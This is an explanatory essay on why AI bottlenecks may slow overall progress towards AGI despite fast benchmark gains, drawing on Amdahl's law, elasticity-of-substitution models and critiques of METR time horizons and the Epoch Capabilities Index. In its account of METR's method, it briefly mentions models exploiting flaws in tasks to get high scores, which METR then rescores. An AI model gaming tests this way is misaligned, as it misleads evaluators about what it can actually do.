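# Engineering bottlenecks on the path to AGI: why fast visible progress can coexist with slower overall advance

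## What do AGI, a bottleneck and the pace of progress mean here?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic aim to build it, and their systems keep setting records on tests of mathematics, programming and science. But the people who build these systems still report obstacles. The systems show weak judgment when answers can't be checked automatically, are unreliable over long tasks, and can't learn on the job. Other obstacles lie in the supply of chips, electricity and data, in the research process, and in the work of making AI safe. An obstacle is a bottleneck if it limits the output of the whole process, so that improving the other steps helps little. For example, if a bakery's only oven is already full all day, hiring a second person to knead won't let it sell more bread.

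### How companies build and run an AI system

Most of the systems in question are large language models. A model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Companies set the weights by training the model.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. A training program feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model would have given the fragment that actually came next. Over trillions of repetitions, the predictions become good. To finish sentences about chemistry reliably, a model has to pick up some chemistry. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that predicting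 the next word requires grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, so a model that does it well can take on an open-ended range of requests.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure marks them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Scoring is easiest on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check, such as code that must pass tests or a mathematics problem with a known answer. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that by October 2025 developers were using RL to improve the reasoning of all major general-purpose models, with the most striking results where answers are easy to verify. RL can also train a model to use tools. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 learned to search the web partway through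 its reasoning this way, as an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology explains.

Better pretraining helps reinforcement learning. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says in an interview quoted by R&D World that it "makes all the other steps much easier", because the model starts out more capable and makes fewer mistakes in its own attempts.

A finished model can serve as a chatbot, which gives one answer to each question. It can also run as an agent, which works through many steps with little human input, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. The difference is mostly ordinary software around the model, which METR, a Berkeley group that evaluates AI systems, calls a "scaffold" in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model writes a command, and the scaffold executes it and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. This loop continues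 until the model finishes or reaches a limit on time or text. The weights set in training usually don't change while the agent runs.

### AGI and transformative AI

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive often mean different things by it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including feats such as devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. He expects full AGI to arrive three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

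Demis Hassabis, who runs the same company, reserves the term AGI for something close to the upper end of Legg's scale. In a January 2026 interview, transcribed in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026), he described AGI as having "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". These include physics like Einstein's and painting like Picasso's, and he adds physical skill to them. One test he proposes, quoted in Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO*, is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity.

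A timeline, or forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, is hard to interpret without knowing how the milestone is defined. In December 2025 Legg gave minimal AGI an even chance by 2028; a month later Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away. Their forecasts were closer than they look, because Legg's full AGI would arrive between about 2031 and 2034, within Hassabis's range. Hassabis has since moved his forecast to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He had said in February, in The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, that his definition "has never changed", so he seems to have changed his forecast rather than his definition.

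Other definitions are easier to meet. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Datadog's *Scaling AI Infrastructure at OpenAI* (2019), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Jensen Huang, who heads the chip designer Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists, but R&D World notes that he set a low bar, requiring only an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first large language models. He treats generality and skill as separate dimensions, so those models could be general despite being clumsy, just as a pocket calculator is narrow despite being superhuman at arithmetic.

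"Nearly all the cognitive work people can do" falls between Legg's two levels. It includes the work of specialists, which minimal AGI need not be able to do, but it doesn't require achievements like Einstein's or the physical skill of an athlete.

Transformative AI is a different kind of term, because it refers to effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a greater one. He also gave a more detailed version with three alternative conditions:

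- AI could do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI could do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half of the world's wages.
- A technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

A change "comparable to the industrial revolution" is a high bar. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, complained that readers tended to picture something much smaller. He charted six measures of human welfare and power to show that the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death and the two world wars. The bar is also vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that nobody has made clear what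 such a change would consist of.

Transformative AI could come without AGI. Karnofsky's example is a system that greatly speeds up a few important sciences but lacks many other human abilities. AGI could also come well before any transformation. AI as Normal Technology argues that businesses must first develop products, retrain staff and reorganise, while laws and norms adjust, and that this took decades for electricity and computing. These bottlenecks in the spread of AI through the economy would not delay AGI itself, but a forecast of transformative AI has to allow for them.

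### Test scores, real work and the pace of the field

"AI progress" can refer to at least three quantities, and arguments about bottlenecks go wrong when people slide from one to another.

Test scores are the easiest to observe. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the tasks are usually well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that office work is often none of these. Tasks depend on other tasks and other people, goals shift midway, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Developers can also optimize for the tests themselves. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes the extreme case, "benchmaxxing", in which scores rise while the ability the benchmark is meant to measure lags behind.

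The share of real work that people can hand to AI is a separate measure, which tends to rise with test scores, but unevenly. In the November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a series on the company's own use of AI, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs and 25% of writing code for the systems that serve models to users. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate the length of the tasks that agents can complete inside AI companies.

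The speed at which the whole field moves towards AGI can't be measured directly, so researchers infer it from the dates of discoveries or from how steeply test scores climb over time. These signs can conflict. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found a marked change of pace in mathematical discoveries and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, but no comparable change in public records of algorithmic progress, such as contests to train a small language model or an image classifier as fast as possible. AI had contributed to some of those records, and METR staff called the result "somewhat of a puzzle". By contrast, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports METR's best guess that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate covers the kinds of task that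 are easy to measure and rests partly on test scores, so it shares some of the weaknesses of tests.

A bottleneck on the path to AGI is whatever limits the pace of the field while test scores rise. It can be temporary, and once it is removed, something else limits the pace. For example, several teams at OpenAI have held office hours for researchers whose experiments would not run. The September 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that attendance had fallen as agents took over the troubleshooting, and that one team had stopped holding the sessions.

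### Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A time horizon expresses an agent's ability as a length of task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR maintains it. METR first pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success:

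P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the formula gives a success rate of one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter. If β is 1, it is a quarter of h. Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a time horizon of eight hours does not mean that the agent runs for eight hours. It also does not mean that the agent can replace an employee for a day, because the professionals METR hires start each task without prior context, as a new recruit would. A thousand-hour task has to be one coherent piece of work, not a thousand separate one-hour problems. Time horizons differ by orders of magnitude across domains (METR, 2026), so each figure applies only to the kind of task tested.

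The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses another difficulty, which is that benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Once the best models score close to 100%, a test can no longer tell them apart, and a newer, harder test has no scores for older models. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, using models that have taken more than one of them to link the tests. A statistical model estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so success on harder benchmarks counts for more. This works because scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated. The scale's units are arbitrary, set by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with others. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, built largely on private benchmarks,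 and hugobowne warns in *Epoch AI* that AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems can now do work that until recently required trained specialists. In 2026 AI helped settle an 87-year-old mathematical problem, as Rodriguez recounts. By September OpenAI had what it calls an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September, the company said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Legg called such declarations premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun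 safety controls, FT reports*. Hassabis has named continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after training), memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems.

In a September post, OpenAI reported that by August 2026 its agents were doing about three workdays of work for every workday of human labour, and each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But it also wrote that "the overall pace of progress likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics", because research has many steps and a failure at any one of them can hold up the rest.

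## How can one part improve quickly while the whole advances slowly?

OpenAI's caution follows from a rule that the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. Amdahl was interested in how much faster a program runs when engineers speed up only part of it. If that part takes a share s of the original running time and becomes k times faster, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of

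1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here 1 − s is the time everything else takes, which doesn't change, and s/k is the time the improved part now takes.

The same arithmetic applies to people's work. Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour project writing code and the other half deciding what to try, and an AI agent makes the coding 12 times faster. The project now takes 20 hours of deciding and 1 hour 40 minutes of coding, so it goes 1.85 times as fast. If the agent instead made 90% of the work 10 times faster, the project would go 5.3 times as fast. Even if that 90% took no time, the project would go only 10 times as fast, because the other 10% would take as long as before.

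*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a motor factory where a robot took over the soldering of cables. The time for that stage of production fell from about 319 seconds to between 160 and 176, so the stage could handle 81% to 99% more motors. But each motor needs about 3,200 seconds of work in all, so the engineers estimated that the output of the whole process would rise by only about 5%. Amdahl's law gives the same result, with the stage making up about a tenth of the work (s) and running a little under twice as fast (k).

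### Complements and substitutes

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with faster machines often take on bigger jobs instead. A researcher who still spends 90% of the week on a step that is now 10 times faster gets through 9.1 times as much work, rather than the 5.3 times given by Amdahl's law. But all the extra work is in the faster step. If that step is running simulations, there are now ten times as many simulations for the same number of decisions, and the extra ones may add little.

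How much they add depends on how well one input can stand in for another. Economists often describe this with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, and K and L are the amounts of two inputs. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on K. The number ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, through the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Roughly, σ is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1, like dough and oven space, and substitutes if it is above 1, like gas and electric heating. When σ = 0, the scarcer input alone determines output, as with left and right shoes.

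Suppose K stays at 1, α is one half, and L grows from a starting value of 1. Output also starts at 1 and then rises as follows:

| L grows | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000-fold | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

With σ at 0.5, the scarce input caps output at double its starting level, however much L there is. With σ at 2 there is no cap, and abundance of L makes up for the shortage of K. (At σ = 0.5 the CES function gives exactly the same numbers as Amdahl's law, with α in place of 1 − s and L in place of k.)

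In AI research, L could be the thinking that AI systems do and K whatever is in short supply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists human labour, data and several uses of computing power as candidates for K. The cap is very sensitive to σ when σ is just below 1. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates a cap of 4 times the starting pace when σ is about 0.67, 32 times at 0.83, and 1,024 times at 0.91. Estimates of σ from the wider economy imply caps from about 2 to about 100. For AI research itself, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ at either 2.58 or about zero, depending on how the inputs are specified.

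These caps are somewhat doubtful even where the estimate of σ is good. Forethought points out that the estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas adding huge numbers of AI researchers would change it by several orders of magnitude. A reader commenting on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives another reason for doubt, using an imagined world with today's computing power but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than usual. People there could use the same formula to conclude that billions of superintelligences would make progress only about four times faster than Bob. Yet real AI companies already make progress far more than four times faster than Bob would. A cap therefore means little unless someone has measured how much each input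 contributes at the starting point.

### The weak-link argument

The economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to the whole economy. Production involves many tasks, and if they are complements, the tasks in shortest supply, or "weak links", limit total output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of the desktop computer, which has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s. Its users are not 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer can invert it almost instantly. The argument is compatible with fast progress in AI, and Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that Jones accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly.

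Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the idea. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider automating half of all paid work, or about a third of GDP, as a stand-in for automating cognitive work. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.75, it would more than triple, so the finding of small gains depends heavily on tasks being strong complements.

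Jones and Tonetti's historical evidence also supports this. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Growth came mostly from moving machines into new tasks. The exact figure is shaky, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, which they call a "heroic measurement", and because the 87% falls to 57% if σ is 0.1.

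### Why the bottleneck moves

When AI speeds up one step of a job, the other steps take up a larger share of the time. Suppose AI makes nine hours of a ten-hour job go ten times faster. The job now takes 1.9 hours, and the step that AI didn't speed up has gone from 10% of the time to 53%. Further speeding up the fast step helps less and less. Another 1% improvement in its speed makes the whole job only 0.47% faster, and after a 100-fold speed-up the figure would be 0.08%. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives the same rule for research budgets, where a 1% improvement in machines raises the rate of progress by 1% times the share of spending that goes to machines.

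In its September post, OpenAI predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take a growing share of its own researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It also predicts that computing power may matter more as other constraints ease. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people's work could shift towards checking that AI has designed and run experiments correctly.

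The shift also eases the bottleneck, because the slow step gets more attention. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply together. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on the rest. With σ at 0.5, infinitely productive machines on half of all research tasks would double the rate of progress if the people and money in the other half stayed the same. In Benjamin Jones's model, the laboratory moves its whole budget to that other half, and the rate quadruples.

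Jones and Tonetti's calculations for software and cognitive work hold everything else fixed, so they leave out workers moving to the tasks that remain. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth, the faster workers move to those tasks, the weaker the bottleneck. A researcher who no longer has to debug code can spend the same afternoon choosing experiments, but a programmer would need years to become an electrician.

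### When a slow step stops holding things back

Some slow steps are habits. If a research team waits for a weekly meeting where senior staff approve experiments, but the meeting almost never changes a plan, the team can drop it and lose little. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) restates the economist Pascual Restrepo's formal test for whether a task is necessary. A task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of the task done or the value of one more unit of it. For a bakery, baking is a bottleneck, but painting the shop sign by hand isn't, because the bakery could expand indefinitely with the signs it has and gain little from another.

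Firms can also reorganise work around a step that they do need. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work in which every step is essential, the σ = 0 case, but a firm can let AI carry out several consecutive steps as a chain, with a person checking only the final output. For example, AI might fetch data, analyse it and draft a report, with a data scientist checking only the report. Suppose a check takes 20 minutes, the AI's time is negligible, and a failed check means redoing the work it covered. If AI gets each step right 90% of the time, checking three steps separately takes 67 minutes on average, while checking only the final output takes 27. If AI gets each step right half the time, checking only the final output is slower, taking 160 minutes on average instead of 120.

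The firm in this example should switch at a success rate of about 58%. Below that rate, better AI shortens the work but leaves all three checks in place, while above it two of the checks are no longer needed. The firm may even give AI a step that a person would do better, because giving it to the person would break the chain. Demirer and colleagues find some support for this in data on how people use AI. The steps that AI performs tend to be adjacent in a workflow, and AI is more likely to perform a given step when it also performs the neighbouring ones. These data are evidence of how people organise work with AI, but they don't show how much time people save.

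Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods. Forethought cites Charles Jones's 2003 explanation that people gradually invent techniques that make good use of whatever has become plentiful. It adds that a weak-link formula may be the wrong model for AI research, because there are several routes to better AI and only one has to avoid the shortage. For instance, if large experiments are too expensive, researchers might learn enough from small ones. Forethought also suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks, but nobody has yet observed this.

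AI may also learn to do the slow step itself. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti treat new ideas as if they helped with all tasks equally. In practice, whoever removes a bottleneck stands to earn a lot, so companies will aim their research at it. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model, because slow growth in human labour is the main drag on growth there. Coey hasn't built this revised model, so the proposals show where the forecast could fail but not by how much. The incentive to remove a bottleneck also doesn't guarantee that the research will succeed.

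### Why the last step can bring a sudden acceleration

Amdahl's law implies that automating a job step by step brings small gains at first and much larger ones near the end. If a job has ten equal steps and AI makes each step it takes over 1,000 times faster, automating five steps makes the whole job about twice as fast. Automating nine makes it about 9.9 times as fast, and automating all ten makes it 1,000 times as fast. The last step therefore speeds the job up about a hundredfold, compared with about tenfold for the first nine together.

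Automating one task can make a worker slower at the rest, which delays the gains until those tasks are automated too. The economist Philip Trammell argues in *Workflows and Automation* that doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes his example of a programmer who uses a language model to write code and then debugs it. Suppose writing and debugging used to take four hours each. If the programmer is half as productive at debugging code that someone else wrote, debugging now takes eight hours, and automating the writing has saved no time. If AI also takes over the debugging, it saves all eight hours.

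A jump like this requires the last step to be automated all at once. If AI gets better at it gradually, the whole job speeds up gradually too. The last step may also consist of several smaller ones, some of them much harder to automate. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the remaining tasks are automated slowly. When they assume that machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business, average income in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. When they assume the much faster pace of the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, but the result shows how strong the feedback becomes in the model once the weak links are gone.

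If 5% of tasks are essential and always need people, then with σ at 0.3, infinite automation of the other 95% raises output about 3.6-fold, and growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. In the slower simulation, the next 75 years look the same whether these weak links are permanent or machines eventually do everything. Slow growth in the early decades is therefore poor evidence about which will happen.

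## What do the headline measures of progress show, and what do they leave out?

The chart people most often cite as evidence of fast progress towards AGI plots METR's time horizons against the release dates of AI models, and its line climbs steeply. How much the chart shows about the pace of the whole field depends on how METR measures time horizons, and critics have found weaknesses at almost every step.

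### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score. The suite it used until November 2026 combined three collections: SWAA, which consists of very short software actions; HCAST, which has longer tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity; and RE-Bench, which covers research engineering.

The skilled contractors who attempt the tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the times of people who tested the task for faults.

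Next, METR runs the model six times on every task, with limits on time and on the amount of text. Staff look for runs in which the model got a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task, and rescore them. Finally, METR fits the success curve and reads off h, the 50% horizon. The length for any other success rate p follows from the same formula:

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the second factor is one quarter to the power 1/β. The 80% horizon is therefore half the 50% horizon if β is 2 and a sixteenth if β is 0.5. Both horizons come from one fitted curve, so they are not independent measurements.

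A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may always succeed at some of them and always fail at others. METR once estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The curve can also fit the data badly. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. The model failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which pulled the whole curve down.

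### From one hour to 27 hours

When Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March, the best models had horizons of about an hour, and that figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised the measure in January, enlarging the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimating the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, though the models had not changed. METR says the estimates shifted probably because the new tasks had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

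The estimates also became less certain as models improved. METR calculates the uncertainty by resampling the tasks at random many times and repeating the analysis each time. In the table below, the first three rows come from METR's January revision and the last comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
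| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The best models were solving most of METR's task suite, and it had few long tasks left that they might fail. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

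The update of 20 November 2026 raised that ceiling with much longer tasks. On the tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours among public models, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the old doubling time of seven months. Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks.

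METR's January data already gave a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) when the trend was measured from 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) when it was measured from 2024. The new November figure lies between the two, so it does not show that progress sped up during 2026. It does confirm, on harder tasks, that growth since 2023 has been much faster than the original estimate of one doubling every seven months.

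### The tasks that need judgment

The same update included tasks that a computer can't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two, chosen because they resemble parts of AI research that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

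Models improved on the first task. A year earlier, METR rated the best models' designs "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Presumably a design can clear that bar without being one METR would want to use.

This evidence is much thinner than the evidence on coding. The scores for evaluation design are the opinions of staff at one organisation, and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be converted into a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did badly on them.

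Forecasters therefore have a precise trend for AI performance on checkable work, but for judgment they know only the direction of change. If judgment is the bottleneck in research, they lack a precise trend for the ability that limits progress.

### Did capabilities accelerate in 2024?

METR's chart is one of several measures on which progress seems to have sped up around 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four of them:

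- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of writing machine-learning code for unusual problems

Epoch compared eight kinds of curve on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a curve that fits past data well but predicts badly.

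The first three measures had accelerated. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as older models. However, several curves that keep bending upwards predicted nearly as well. Epoch could therefore show that progress had sped up, but not whether it had moved to a new steady rate or was still accelerating.

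Progress on WeirdML V2 did not accelerate, and a single straight line fitted the scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the rate of progress.

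The three measures that accelerated draw mostly on programming and mathematics. AI companies have focused on both, and reinforcement learning suits both because a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that a computer can't check.

Gregory Lewis suggests that part of the acceleration comes from the tests rather than from faster improvement in the models. His explanation depends on a test's discrimination, which is how sharply success rates separate stronger models from weaker ones. Suppose a model's success rate on a single step rises from 95% to 97%. Its score rises by two percentage points on a one-step task, but from 36% to 54% on a 20-step task where every step must go right. Steady improvement in the model would therefore look faster on the long task than on the short one.

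Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that METR's old suite had such a seam, between SWAA and HCAST. SWAA's short actions make up roughly the easiest quarter of the tasks, and scores began to rise faster at about the point where models had solved them and moved on to HCAST. The ECI has a similar seam, because developers released many new benchmarks in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and these discriminate between models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. WeirdML is a single test with a uniform design, so Lewis would expect it to show no acceleration.

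Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and Epoch's account also explains the pattern. A test of uniform design in ordinary programming or mathematics, spanning several years before and after 2024, would help to separate the two accounts, because only Epoch's predicts a change of pace on such a test. Until someone runs one, the agreement between the ECI and METR's chart is weaker support for an acceleration than it looks, because the two may share a flaw.

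### Clean tasks, newcomers' times and guesses

Critics of METR's chart also object to the tasks and the human completion times. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* begins with differences that METR itself had listed between its tasks and real ones. METR scores every task automatically, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgments. None of the tasks involves working with or competing against other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few carry a heavy penalty for a mistake.

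METR has some direct evidence that this matters. It gave AI agents from early 2025 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but nobody could use as it stood, because of missing tests, bad formatting or poor quality. METR cautions that the sample is too small for the exact numbers to mean much.

The human times are biased upward because contractors who are new to the code take longer than the people who would normally do the work. Lewis cites METR's finding that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as the contractors on tasks taken from METR's code. A 27-hour horizon could shrink to less than three hours if measured against people who know the code.

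METR's main reply to such objections is that the slope of the trend matters more than the horizon of any one model. If every estimate of how long humans take were ten times too high, all the horizons would shrink tenfold and the doubling time would stay the same. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would make up a tenfold shortfall in about a year and a hundredfold shortfall in about two. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found exponential growth outside software too, although horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

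The calculations behind this reply hold up fairly well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis, allowing for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between contractors would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

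But the reply works only if the error is about the same for short and long tasks and stays the same over time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger contractors, which would distort the slope. In the January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. METR reports its economist Tom Cunningham's concern that a consistent error in those estimates would misstate how much progress accelerated in 2025.

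Better data would be expensive, since timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of specialist work. The gap between performance on tests and performance in real work may also be changing. Naam argues from companies' internal data that it is widening. If so, results on METR's tasks overstate both AI's current ability at real work and how fast that ability is improving.

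Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about language models, objects to the 50% threshold. In May 2026, some commentators said a new Anthropic model had "broken" the chart. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite still had plenty of room at 80% success and more at 95%. METR says the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. It expects the same at higher success rates but can't check, because measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks of each length, with fewer than 1% of them faulty.

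### Equal steps on the chart may not be equal steps in ability

Lewis's broadest objection would stand even with better tasks and more contractors. Describing progress as steady, exponential or slowing down requires a scale on which each step is the same size. Degrees Celsius form such a scale, but test scores don't. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets 4, but not 50% better.

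The ECI estimates ability and difficulty together, which appears to solve this problem. But its formula for converting scores into ability assumes a particular S-shaped curve, and that assumption determines the size of the measured gap between two models. Lewis compares the ECI with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only by convention.

Lewis found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises almost in a straight line with the percentage of tasks solved, with the horizon doubling about every 6 percentage points. The exponential chart of time horizons and the much gentler chart of test scores therefore show nearly the same data on different axes, even though time horizons look like a safer measure because they have real units and a real zero.

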